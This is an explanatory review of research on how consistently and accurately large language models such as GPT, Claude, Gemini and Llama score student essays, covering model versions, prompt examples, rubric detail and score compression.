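Inconsistent scores weaken the case for using ChatGPT on drafts, even though an error of a point does little damage if a teacher grades the final version. Tate suggested that students could treat revision "almost like a game", trying to raise their score, but this only works if the score reflects changes in the essay. In the test on 30 history essays, two GPT-3.5 runs at the low temperature setting gave the same essay different scores 41% of the time, so a student could have resubmitted an unchanged draft and received a higher score.

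## Six dated GPT versions given the same 118 prompts

In the 2024 study of scored examples, Yoshida ran the same essays and prompts through three snapshots each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, dated June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024. Tate and colleagues, by contrast, changed the essays along with the model.

Yoshida mainly wanted to know which examples to put in a prompt, and whether good ones could make GPT-3.5, at about a tenth of the price, as useful as GPT-4. Tests on six versions showed that advice about examples mostly didn't carry over from one snapshot to the next.

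### The essays and the prompts

The essays came from TOEFL11, a public collection of 12,100 English essays by non-native speakers on eight questions. Experts had scored them with a five-point rubric, but the collection records only three levels: low, medium and high. Yoshida took three essays at each level for each question, 72 in all.

Every prompt contained the rubric, the essay question and the essay to be scored. Only the examples varied. One prompt had none, and the others had one, two or three, in every possible sequence of levels (low then high, high then low, and so on). Yoshida filled each of the 39 sequences with three different sets of essays, which made 117 prompts with examples and 118 in total. The abstract gives 119, but Yoshida reports 50,976 ratings, which matches 118 prompts, 72 essays and six models. The temperature was 0.

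Since the collection has no five-point scores, Yoshida labelled the high, medium and low examples 4, 3 and 2. These numbers had worked better than 5, 3 and 1 in a trial on 200 essays. But the trial used only the June 2023 GPT-3.5, so in this small respect the prompts favoured that version over the other five.

### Majority label bias and recency bias

Majority label bias is a tendency to give the score that most of the examples have. Recency bias is a tendency to give the score of the last example. Researchers had already found both in sentiment analysis, where a model labels a text as positive or negative.

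To look for them in essay scoring, Yoshida used the 81 prompts with three examples and fitted a linear regression for each essay and each model:

score ÷ 5 = a + b₁(number of high examples) + b₂(number of medium) + b₃(number of low) + b₄(last is high) + b₅(last is medium) + b₆(last is low)

The last three variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Yoshida rescaled all six to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then averaged each coefficient over the 72 essays. Rescaling makes the coefficients comparable but hard to interpret.

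In the January 2024 GPT-3.5, the coefficient for a low last example is −0.0207. A third of the prompts ended with a low example, so that variable has a standard deviation of 0.47. Dividing the coefficient by 0.47 and multiplying by 5 shows that, with the same mix of examples, putting a low one last lowered scores by 0.22 points on the five-point scale, compared with the average of the three possible endings. Replacing a high ending with a low one lowered scores by 0.38 points. In the June 2023 GPT-4, the same swap lowered them by only about 0.06 points.

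In GPT-3.5, the number of examples at each level mattered less than the ending, and its effect was not always in the expected direction. In the January version, including more low-scoring examples slightly raised the scores, whereas a bias toward the most common level would have lowered them.

### A last example that helps one version and hurts the next

A shift in scores can bring them closer to the human scores or take them further away, so Yoshida ran another regression with the same six variables to predict each prompt's QWK. The last column below converts the coefficients into the change in QWK from replacing a high last example with a low one.

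| GPT-3.5 version | Scores without examples | Coefficient, low last | Coefficient, high last | Change in QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Too high | +0.0240 | −0.0194 | +0.09 |
| November 2023 | Too low | −0.0189 | +0.0291 | −0.10 |
| January 2024 | Too many mediums | −0.0038 (not significant) | +0.0234 | −0.06 |

Yoshida argues that a weak essay as the last example pulls scores down, which corrected the June version, which scored too high, and worsened the November version, which already scored too low. This is plausible for these two versions, though Yoshida says it doesn't explain all of the results. Yoshida also writes that a low-scoring last example hurt the January version, but that coefficient is close to zero. There is stronger evidence that a high-scoring last example helped the January version.

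A teacher who tested several prompts on the June version might reasonably have chosen one that ended with a weak essay. With the November version, that choice would have reduced agreement with human raters.

Choosing the right levels and order isn't enough either. The six variables explained 52% of the variation in QWK between prompts for the June GPT-3.5, about a third for its two successors, and 8% to 31% for the GPT-4 versions. Much of the rest may depend on which essays served as examples, but Yoshida did not analyse their content.

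### The oldest GPT-4 did best

Of the six versions, the June 2023 GPT-4 had the highest average QWK and varied least from prompt to prompt. When its prompt included no examples, its scores were fairly balanced across the three levels. Both of its successors tended to give scores that were too low, although other research at the time had suggested they were the better models.

The January 2024 GPT-4 agreed best with the human scores when it was given no examples, at least on these essays. Duolingo's team, by contrast, had found that one example per category greatly improved GPT-4's scoring. The November and January versions of GPT-3.5 improved with most sets of examples, and some of those prompts produced closer agreement with the human scores than the November GPT-4 did.

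Running one fixed prompt on an old and a new version therefore tests how well the prompt suits each version as well as how well each can score. If agreement falls, the new version may only need different examples, or none. A user can easily check this by also running the new version without examples before rejecting it. Yoshida recommends evaluating each minor version separately.

### Seventy-two essays and three levels

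The sample is small, at 72 essays. If a model uses the three levels equally often, moving one essay from the correct level to a neighbouring one lowers QWK by about 0.01, so the swing of 0.10 in the November GPT-3.5 amounts to about ten essays. The significance tests for QWK also compare prompts that were all used to score the same essays. The tests are therefore evidence that the effect holds for different sets of examples, but other essays might give a different result.

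The three-level scale hides some changes and exaggerates others. Yoshida counted a model's 4s and 5s as high, its 3s as medium and anything lower as low. A new version that gave a 4 to every essay that used to get a 5 would look unchanged, even though it scored those essays one point more severely. The same one-point drop from 4 to 3 would move every affected essay from high to medium. The labels on the examples have a similar problem, since an essay that experts had given a 5 would appear in the prompt as a 4, next to a rubric that might well describe it as a 5.

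Yoshida's later study of rubric detail scored all 12,100 essays, but it used other models and kept the three levels, so it can't show how far the version effects generalise.

### Newer generations of GPT and Llama

GPT may not improve much in the few months between snapshots. Across the 65 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 usually agreed with human raters more closely than GPT-3.5 did. But QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many values were below 0.70, a common benchmark for automated scoring.

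The advantage of newer models is much less clear in later generations. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, as well as three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models scored 1,783 letters to a newspaper by American school students, 1,569 stories about patience, and 1,917 essays by university students learning English. The basic prompt had the question, the rubric and the score range. Another version added two essays with their human scores. The table gives QWK with a human rater, first without examples and then with two:

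| Model | Letters | Stories | Learners' essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.12 | 0.20 → 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 → 0.34 | 0.15 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 → 0.22 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.17 → 0.44 | 0.12 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.19 → 0.46 | 0.19 → 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.15 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.33 | 0.34 → 0.30 |

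Two human raters agreed with each other at 0.72 on both the letters and the stories, and none of the models came close to that. Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement from one generation to the next. They call the gains from examples modest and inconsistent, which seems too cautious for QWK, since it rose in 17 of the 18 cases.

Without examples in the prompt, Llama 4 was the best model on the learners' essays and seemed clearly better than Llama 3. With two examples, Llama 3 was the best model on all three sets of essays. As in Yoshida's study, which version did better depended on the prompt.

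A low QWK here doesn't always mean that a model ranked the essays poorly. Llama 3's scores on the letters correlated at 0.57 with the human scores, but had a QWK of only 0.30 without examples. Most models gave too many middling scores. Mathew and colleagues also noticed that models often scored short, thin essays too high if they addressed the question, and well-developed essays too low if they had minor errors. Human raters seemed more forgiving of such errors, since every essay with a top human score contained at least one error flagged by a grammar checker.

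GPT-3.5 was the biggest outlier. It gave the letters mostly 1s and 2s, and its average error was 56% of the score range, or 2.8 points on a scale from 1 to 6. In contrast, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 that Yoshida tested scored too high. The two studies used different essays and prompts, and they may also have used different snapshots of the model, but Mathew and colleagues don't date theirs.

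The models differ in size as well as generation. GPT-5 mini is a smaller, cheaper relative of GPT-5, so its failure to beat GPT-4.1 on most of these tests doesn't show how GPT-5 would have done. But a school that picks models by price could realistically switch to a newer, smaller model.

### Ten models with the same rater's guidance

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, gave ten models much fuller guidance. Thirty American college students produced 120 responses to four tasks from AP Chinese, a US exam for secondary school students. Two certified raters and all ten models gave each response a holistic score from 0 to 6 and three analytic scores. The team added models over about a year and a half, as companies released them.

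One of the human raters wrote the guidance. For a story based on four pictures, it included the rubric, two sample responses for each of the seven scores, and advice to judge the response as a whole but give most weight to completing the task. The rubric for the story also described an email, and the guidance was inconsistent about incomplete stories. A story that covered only three pictures was to get a 3 "regardless of the quality of their language use and delivery", but a few lines later it could get a 2 for weak language.

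The table shows the holistic results for most of the models. Average scores and QWKs are means over the four tasks, and each model's QWK is also averaged over the two human raters.

| Rater | Average score | Severity (logits) | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 3.62 | −0.37 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 3.34 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 3.28 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.01 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 3.19 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
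| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.45 | −0.14 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 2.52 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.57 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Human rater 1 | 3.49 | −0.20 | 0.70 with rater 2 |
| Human rater 2 | 3.93 | −0.81 | 0.70 with rater 1 |

Logits are the units of the Rasch model. If one rater is one logit more severe than another, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are about 2.7 times lower. Zero is the average severity of the twelve raters in the study, so the numbers would change with a different group.

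OpenAI's models became more severe in the order listed, and the combined analytic scores show the same pattern. Agreement with the human raters, however, was the same for ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, rose with 4o and fell with o1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.0 was about a logit more severe than Gemini 1.5 and agreed less with the human raters. Full guidance with 14 sample responses did not prevent these differences. Sunkavalli also found shifts in severity between models from 2025 and 2026.

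The human raters differed by 0.61 logits, more than ChatGPT 4 differed from o1. A model can therefore look severe or well calibrated depending on which human it is compared with. In 32 of 40 comparisons, the models' holistic scores agreed more closely with those of the rater who had written the guidance. The models may have learned that rater's standards from the prompt, or the other rater may have scored too leniently to match the models.

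With only 30 responses per task, the order of the models could easily change in another sample. The preprint supports using ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026), keeps that conclusion but warns against using the study to rank models or pick a single best one.

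## University essays marked by ChatGPT under different guidance

Jiao, Song and Lee kept the guidance the same and changed the model. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) tested different instructions on the same 50 university essays, using two versions of ChatGPT. They wanted to know whether students could rely on ChatGPT to estimate the marks (scores) their work would get.

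### Four sets of instructions

First-year bioscience students at a UK university each wrote about 1,500 words on one of 21 questions and kept a log of how they developed the essay. One academic marked each essay and its log from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, and the overall mark combined these using the course's weights. Kay and colleagues picked the 50 essays from a pool of 450 to cover a wide range of marks, though few essays in the pool scored below 50 or above 80.

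The two versions were GPT-4o, which was current when the work began, and GPT-5.1 Instant, which came out before the analysis ended. The team used ChatGPT's website, as a student would, and developed the prompts on an essay that was not one of the 50.

The table shows how far ChatGPT's average overall mark was from the human average of 66.1. The last column shows how much smaller the standard deviation of ChatGPT's marks was than that of the human marks, averaged over the criteria.

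| What ChatGPT received | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Spread lost (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and essay | +1.2 (not significant) | −3.6 | 2.9, 3.5 |
| Rubric, with the essays one after another in the same chat | +7.1 | +7.3 | 5.3, 5.8 |
| The same, plus human marks | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 | 4.0 to 4.7 |
| The same, plus human marks and feedback | +5.2 | +2 to +4 | 4.0 to 4.7 |

Marking the essays in one long chat raised GPT-4o's average by about 6 points and GPT-5.1's by about 11. A British degree class spans 10 points. Duolingo's precaution of starting a new conversation for every essay therefore looks worthwhile. A teacher who pastes students' essays one by one into the same chat is using the method that produced the highest marks here.

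Kay and colleagues speculate that ChatGPT's marking shifted upward as it went through the essays, but they didn't check whether later essays got higher marks than earlier ones. The essays also always came in the same order. However, the two versions moved in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely.

With just the rubric and an essay, GPT-5.1's marks averaged 4.8 points lower than GPT-4o's. In the long chat, the two averages were almost the same, so comparing the versions only there would have suggested that the upgrade made no difference to the average mark.

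Adding human marks brought the averages part of the way back down, and adding feedback as well didn't help GPT-4o. With either addition, the ChatGPT versions' marks were still less spread out than with the rubric alone, which was the condition with the least guidance.

### A 50 and an 80 that get the same mark

The average overall marks look tolerable in most of the table. To see what happened to individual essays, Kay and colleagues modelled how ChatGPT's marks changed with the human mark. Here are the predictions for a weak essay and a strong one:

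| | Human mark | Predicted ChatGPT mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak essay | 50 | about 66 | +16 |
| Strong essay | 80 | about 67 | −13 |
| Average of the two | 65 | about 66.5 | +1.5 |

ChatGPT's average mark for the two essays is only a point and a half off the human marker's, because its two errors nearly cancel. But the human marker put one essay at the bottom of the lower second class and the other well into the first class, while ChatGPT would put both in the upper second.

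The paper concludes that the models "broadly recognise better and weaker essays" but compress the range. That seems generous, because the predicted ChatGPT mark rose by only 0.038 points for each extra point from the human marker, or about one point for every 30. If ChatGPT had ranked the essays well but bunched its marks together, someone could rescale the marks to widen the range. With a slope this close to zero, rescaling would mostly magnify differences unrelated to the human mark.

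However, some of the gap comes from the human marks. Each essay had one marker, and an essay with an unusually high mark is more likely than others to have had a generous one. If two human markers had the same average (66) and spread, and their marks correlated at 0.6, essays that the first marked at 80 would average about 74 from the second, and essays marked at 50 would average about 56. That would explain roughly 6 points of each error in the table, but not the rest. Kay and colleagues recommend comparing models with a consensus of several markers, and Sunkavalli's audit tests compression against a second human rater.

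The marks for separate criteria were further off than the overall marks. In the long chat, GPT-4o's average content mark was 16.1 points too high. With only the rubric, its average presentation mark was 8 points too low. On a single essay, the organisation mark could be off by as much as 40 points. Combining seven criteria into one mark averages out many of these errors, but a student deciding what to fix needs the separate marks.

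### What this means for a student with a draft

Kay and colleagues advise students not to use ChatGPT to benchmark their work, and suggest comparing drafts with the descriptions in the marking criteria or taking part in structured peer feedback instead. In Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), Kay adds that the models tested can't replace human tutors in giving students predicted grades.

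The headline of Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) is accurate for most of the averages, but ChatGPT is likely to give a lower mark than a human to an essay the human would give an 80. Weak students probably have the most to lose, since a student whose essay would get a 50 from a human might see a 66 from ChatGPT and stop revising.

Having ChatGPT mark an essay again would not reveal the problem, because repeated marks were similar. The team had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each mark 15 of the essays five times in separate chats, using only the rubric. For a typical essay, the overall mark had a standard deviation of 1.5 points with GPT-4o and 2.0 with GPT-5.1. A student who tried three times and got 66, 67 and 65 could easily take that as confirmation that the marks were accurate.

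The study tested ChatGPT's marks, not its comments, so it doesn't rule out asking ChatGPT to find a gap in an argument. The versions it tested are also old, as ChatGPT had reached 5.5 by the time the team submitted the paper.

### Newer models at three universities

Compression also appeared with newer models and prompts that took much more effort to write. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a project led by the University of Cambridge, compares AI marks with official marks on 761 psychology essays. The essays came from 125 student volunteers, who had written them for coursework and exams between 2022 and 2025.

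The team tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0. They wrote 27 prompts for each model by combining three choices:

- **Criteria:** no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **Mark distribution:** no information, the expected distribution of marks, or the distribution with an explicit instruction to correct for bias.
- **Procedure:** one overall mark straight away, separate marks for each criterion followed by an overall mark, or a grade band followed by an exact mark.

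They used 153 of the essays to choose the best prompt for each of the three models, then combined the models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

| University | Essays | Same degree class as the human mark | Average gap in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

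The University of Cambridge summarised this as a match around half the time, which is the unweighted average of the three percentages. But Manchester Metropolitan supplied 60% of the essays and had the lowest agreement, so about 44% of all essays got the right class.

These results are slightly biased in the models' favour, because the final analysis included the 153 essays used to choose the prompts along with the other 608. OpRaise gives results only for the best prompts, so we can't tell which of the three choices mattered. A factorial test of prompt wording would be better suited to that question.

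Even with the best prompts, the models' marks were less spread out than the human marks. OpRaise measures this with a compression score, which is 1 when a model preserves the full spread of human marks. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. On average, the models marked essays several points too low when humans had given them 75, and several points too high when humans had given them 50. Combining the models couldn't fix this because all three erred in the same direction.

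The models agreed with each other more than with the examiners. QWK was above 0.74 for every pair of models, but only 0.33 to 0.61 between the models' combined marks and the examiners' marks. A second model's agreement with the first is therefore weaker evidence for a mark than it looks. The models were also very consistent when they re-marked 100 essays over five days. Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%.

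The models seem to share a tendency to give somewhat higher marks to essays that are longer, with more complex sentences and more varied vocabulary. These features had almost no relationship with the human marks, so a student who revised to get a higher mark from the model might just end up writing more.

OpRaise recommends that each university test the exact system it is considering on its own assessments before using it, and keep checking afterwards. The differences between the three universities support this, since a Manchester department that relied on Cambridge's 63% could have been badly misled.

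### Guidance refined to match one professor

Two smaller studies added guidance in stages and looked at the scores after each change. Farzi (2024), in *Calibrating Generative AI for Second Language Writing Assessment*, used 60 timed essays by 30 upper-intermediate learners of English at a Canadian university. The course professor scored them on vocabulary, grammar, organization and overall effectiveness, with up to five points for each. ChatGPT 3.5 then scored them with three successive prompts:

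| Guidance | Average gap in total score | Correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and minimal instructions | −2.45 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Clearer descriptors and advice on interpreting them | −1.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| The same, plus examples of high, middle and low performance | −0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

At first, ChatGPT was too strict and penalised small language errors heavily, even in well-organised essays. The second prompt told it to deduct little for minor errors when the meaning was clear, and to give organisation and argument as much weight as accuracy. The third added examples for each category and a warning not to let one category dominate the score.

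Farzi's test was much easier than Kay's, so its results are less of a success than they look by comparison. Farzi used the same 60 essays at every stage, revised the prompts in response to ChatGPT's mistakes on them, and never tested the final prompts on new essays. Farzi also compared ChatGPT's scores with only one professor's, and nobody knows how closely a second professor would have agreed. The study shows that guidance can bring GPT-3.5's scores closer to one rater's on the essays used to develop that guidance.

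The last row also has a statistical problem. Farzi reports that the remaining gap of 0.95 points was no longer statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.13. The effect size is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, so that standard deviation would be about 7.3 points on a total out of 20, up from about 3.7 at the first stage. The gaps can't realistically have become twice as variable while the correlation rose to 0.94 and kappa to 0.89. Even if the standard deviation had stayed at 3.7, a gap of 0.95 would have been right at the usual threshold for significance. ChatGPT may well still have been a little too strict.

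These figures all measure accuracy, meaning agreement with the professor. Farzi didn't have ChatGPT score any essay twice with the same prompt, so the study did not measure consistency.

### The same grade in every chat

Unlike the first staged study, the second, *ChatGPT as a Stable and Fair Tool for Automated Essay Scoring* (García-Varela, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2025), measured only whether GPT-4o gave the same answer the same grade each time. The answers came from 40 students in a marketing course at an engineering school in Chile, 20 for each of two questions.

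The first test used one student's answer and ten separate chats. Without a rubric, GPT-4o made up five or six criteria each time, and both the criteria and the grade varied from chat to chat. With the instructor's rubric, it used the five required criteria in every chat but also added one of its own, "Justification". In two of the ten chats it added still more criteria, and the grade changed.

The team then rewrote the rubric with a definition for each criterion and an example answer for every possible score. They also specified the output format and banned extra criteria. All ten chats now gave the same grade. The paper attributes part of the improvement to a temperature of 0.1. But like Tate and colleagues, the team only requested that temperature in the prompt rather than setting it, so the improvement probably came from the rest of the guidance.

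When they moved on to ten students, the grades started to vary again. The team added decision tables, which break each criterion into yes-or-no questions that lead to a score, and kept revising the examples until every answer got the same grade in five chats out of five. Then they tried the guidance on answers they hadn't used to refine it:

| Answers | Guidance | One grade in all five chats | Two grades | Three or more |
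|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 used for refining | Decision tables and examples | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The same 10 and 10 new ones | Decision tables and examples | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| The same 20 | Decision tables only | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| 20 answers to a new question | Decision tables drafted by OpenAI's o1 | 11 | 8 | 1 |

The number of answers that got the same grade in all five chats went from 10 out of 10 to 12 out of 20 when ten new answers were added. García-Varela and colleagues mention two of the original ten that lost their perfect consistency. If those were the only two, just four of the ten new answers were graded consistently, a lower rate than the combined figure. Examples seemed to help, but keeping only three for each score worked worse than having none. Preparing and updating the examples also took a lot of work, which the researchers compare to collecting data for fine-tuning.

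The paper calls the resulting grades fair because the same answer usually gets the same grade, which is a narrow meaning of fairness. The paper reports no figures for agreement with the instructor's grades, so GPT-4o could have been consistently too harsh or too generous.

OpenAI also updated GPT-4o between February 12 and 13, 2025, between the grading runs in the first and second rows of the table. With the same prompt and rubric, several of the original ten answers got different grades after the update. Chance is unlikely to explain the change where all five chats agreed on one grade before the update and on a different one afterwards. García-Varela and colleagues recommend recording the model version and date for every grade and re-scoring a fixed set of answers after any change. That set would also need human scores to show whether the new grades are better or worse.

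## How rubric detail and wording change scores

García-Varela's team and Farzi each changed several parts of the guidance at once, so their results don't separate the effect of a longer rubric from that of an added example or a stricter output format. In three other studies that varied the rubric more deliberately, longer rubrics helped in some tests and hurt in others, which raises the question of whether the models use the rubric at all.

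### A rubric of 375 words, 78 words or none

Yoshida's 2025 study used all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays and four fairly cheap models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B. The prompts followed Duolingo's and differed only in their assessment instructions, which were the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word version with one line per score, or just a request to rate the response from 0 to 5.

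For Claude and Llama, the full rubric improved QWK over the short one by less than 0.01, which is statistically significant only because there are so many essays. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference between the two. All three models did significantly worse without a rubric. The short rubric therefore gave nearly all the benefit of the full one, although agreement was only around 0.6 even with a rubric.

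Gemini's QWK, by contrast, fell each time the rubric got more detailed. Yoshida suggests that long prompts can impair some models' reasoning. However, Gemini also gave higher scores as the rubric grew, so its QWK may have fallen because of leniency rather than worse ranking.

The no-rubric condition has a flaw. The printed template mentions following "the rubric below" and also mentions expert rating samples, though the prompts contained no such samples. If the sentence about the rubric stayed in the no-rubric prompt, it referred to a rubric that wasn't there, which may have made the model's scores worse.

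A later experiment gives a better idea of how large these effects are. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), Harada, Yoshida and colleagues used newer models to score 1,100 of the TOEFL11 essays and 179 of the letters Mathew's team used, which American students had written to a newspaper.

| Rubric | QWK, TOEFL11 | QWK, letters |
|---|---|---|
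| Full human rubric | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Simplified | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Score range only | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Score range only, then rewritten by the model | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The rubric hardly mattered on TOEFL11, perhaps partly because the levels are three broad ones and a model doesn't need a rubric to tell weak English from strong English. A rubric helped more on the letters, which have six levels, but the simplified rubric still did at least as well as the original.

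For the last row, the models repeatedly revised the rubric after comparing their scores with human scores, using 200 human-scored essays per collection. The rewritten rubrics contained explicit rules for when to give a particular score. Four of five models improved on the letters and two of five on TOEFL11. Still, this suggests that a rubric's content matters more than its length. The extra words in the official rubric gave the models little useful information, while the rewritten rubric described how these particular raters scored.

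Cutting detail from a rubric can also make a model's scoring worse. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), replacing the detailed rubric for seventh-graders' stories with a generic one lowered a Llama 4 model's QWK from 0.64 to 0.56.

### Twenty-seven prompts on three models

The OpRaise team, whose university results appear above, also published the factorial test of its prompts in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026). All three models scored the 153 psychology essays set aside for choosing prompts, with every combination of the prompt options for criteria, mark distribution and procedure.

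For each prompt, the team calculated the root mean squared error, which measures the typical gap between the model's marks and the human marks and gives large gaps extra weight. They then estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in error across a model's 27 prompts. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Choice | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
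| Criteria: none, summary or full rubric | not significant | not significant | 57% (29–78) |
| Mark distribution: none, given, or given with a warning about compression | 24% (3–48) | not significant | not significant |
| Procedure: direct, by criterion, or grade band first | 32% (6–56) | 35% (8–60) | not significant |

This is why the title calls prompt sensitivity model-specific. Someone who refined the procedure for Gemini because it mattered most for GPT would probably be working on the wrong thing.

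The evidence for that claim is weaker than it looks in the table. The intervals are very wide, and the team analysed each model separately without testing whether the differences between models were significant. A choice that is significant for one model but not another may therefore affect both similarly.

The study also reports the best and worst results at each university:

| University | Best | Error | Worst | Error | Error if every essay got the average mark |
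|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini, full rubric, distribution with warning, direct | 5.84 | Claude, no rubric, no distribution, direct | 10.94 | 6.95 |
| B | GPT, full rubric, no distribution, band first | 9.74 | Gemini, full rubric, distribution, direct | 13.89 | 11.44 |
| C | Gemini, no rubric, distribution with warning, direct | 6.40 | Claude, no rubric, no distribution, by criterion | 10.19 | 7.02 |

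The worst prompts did worse than giving every student the same mark. At university B, both the best and the worst combinations used the full rubric. The best and worst results always came from different models, so the gaps of four or five marks between them aren't due to the prompt alone.

Some of the samples are also smaller than they seem. Corsi and colleagues describe the set as roughly 50 essays per university, but the full study, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), reports that the split left 27 essays from Cambridge, 92 from Manchester Metropolitan and 34 from Nottingham. University A is presumably Cambridge, since its percentages fit 27 essays. The worst prompt there put 13 essays in the right degree class and the best put 20. The best prompt was the top scorer among 81 combinations, so its lead reflects luck and perhaps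 also greater accuracy.

For the full study, the team used one prompt per model across all three universities, because the best prompt for each university was unstable. The chosen prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric, and GPT's contained only the summary. Since the criteria mattered so much for Gemini, the choice of a prompt without them suggests that the full rubric often made its marks worse, as it did for Yoshida's older Gemini model. At university A, though, the best result came from Gemini with the full rubric.

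All three chosen prompts included the expected distribution of marks. This may be the one thing to recommend generally, but calculating the distribution requires a set of human marks.

### One overall score or several separate ones

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models on three much larger collections. The short prompt contained only the scale and, for analytic scoring, the names of the criteria. The long prompt added the full rubric. Neither had scored examples, and the temperature was 0. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five:

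| Collection | Scores | QWK, short → long prompt | Average error, short → long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0: 24,728 essays by American students | One, from 1 to 6 | 0.53 → 0.60 | −0.39 → −0.05 |
| ELLIPSE: 6,482 essays by English learners | Six, from 1 to 5 | 0.32 → 0.24 | −0.66 → −0.83 |
| DREsS: 8,487 essays by learners of English | Three, from 1 to 5 | 0.41 → 0.39 | −0.19 → −0.34 |

The full rubric improved holistic scoring for all five models. In analytic scoring, the short prompt did better in seven of ten comparisons, worse in two, and the same in one. It did better in all five comparisons on DREsS but only two of five on ELLIPSE, so its advantage is less general than the paper's conclusion implies.

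Some of the holistic gain may have come from the format of Llama's scores. With the short prompt, Llama matched the human score exactly on only 17% of the ASAP essays, yet its average absolute error was 0.73 points. If all the scores were whole numbers, the other 83% would be off by at least a point, and the average error couldn't be below 0.83. Unless the table contains a mistake, Llama must often have given fractional scores even though the prompt asked for whole points. With the full rubric, exact agreement rose to 47%.

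Kucia and colleagues suspect that a long analytic rubric imposes too many requirements at once, which interfere with each other and make the model stricter. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) documents a related effect, in which a model's judgment on one criterion shifts depending on which others it assesses at the same time. Interference could explain the results, but Kucia and colleagues didn't test for it. They write that the models scored each criterion independently, but the printed prompt lists all the criteria together. A simple test would be to score one criterion per request, with the same full description.

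The models were harshest on grammar and conventions (mainly spelling and punctuation). With the short prompt, Llama's ELLIPSE scores averaged 1.04 points too low for grammar and 1.05 for conventions, but only 0.12 for cohesion. With the full rubric, grammar scores were still 0.95 points too low, and cohesion scores were 0.55 too low. In Farzi's study, ChatGPT also penalized small errors. Kim and Jo suggest that human raters care more about whether errors get in the way of understanding, while a model examines every error.

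### Subtracting the average error

Because these errors mostly point in one direction, Kucia and colleagues propose estimating them from a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for them. The correction takes two steps:

offset = average of (model score − human score) on the human-scored sample

corrected score = model score − offset

If the model's grammar scores average 1.04 points too low, the offset is −1.04, and subtracting it adds 1.04 points to every essay's grammar score. This correction takes far less work than fine-tuning.

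The paper doesn't report corrected scores, but its figures allow a rough estimate. QWK equals 2 × covariance ÷ (human variance + model variance + squared average error), where covariance measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. For grammar, the published QWK of 0.20 implies a covariance of about 0.19. The two variances add up to 0.77, and the squared average error adds another 1.08. Applying the offset would remove that last term and raise QWK to about 0.49, more than double the published value but still about half a point short of a perfect match. This estimate ignores rounding and the limit at the top of the scale.

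An offset can't help where the errors cancel out. On DREsS, Llama's content scores with the full rubric had a QWK of 0.41 but were only 0.02 points too high on average, so the offset would be practically zero. An offset also doesn't correct score compression.

To find out how many essays the method needs, the team took samples of 5, 10, 15 and so on until a 95% confidence interval for the average error excluded zero. On ELLIPSE, five essays were enough in at least 90% of cases. On ASAP 2.0, the median was 10 essays. However, Llama with the full rubric needed 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other because its average error was close to zero.

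These sample sizes are enough to detect an error, but estimating its size takes more essays. The grammar figures imply that the model's errors on individual essays have a standard deviation of about 0.63 points. With five essays, the 95% margin on the average error would be nearly 0.8 points either way, so a teacher would know that the model was too harsh but not whether to add a quarter of a point or almost two points. With 50 essays, the margin would shrink to about 0.2 points.

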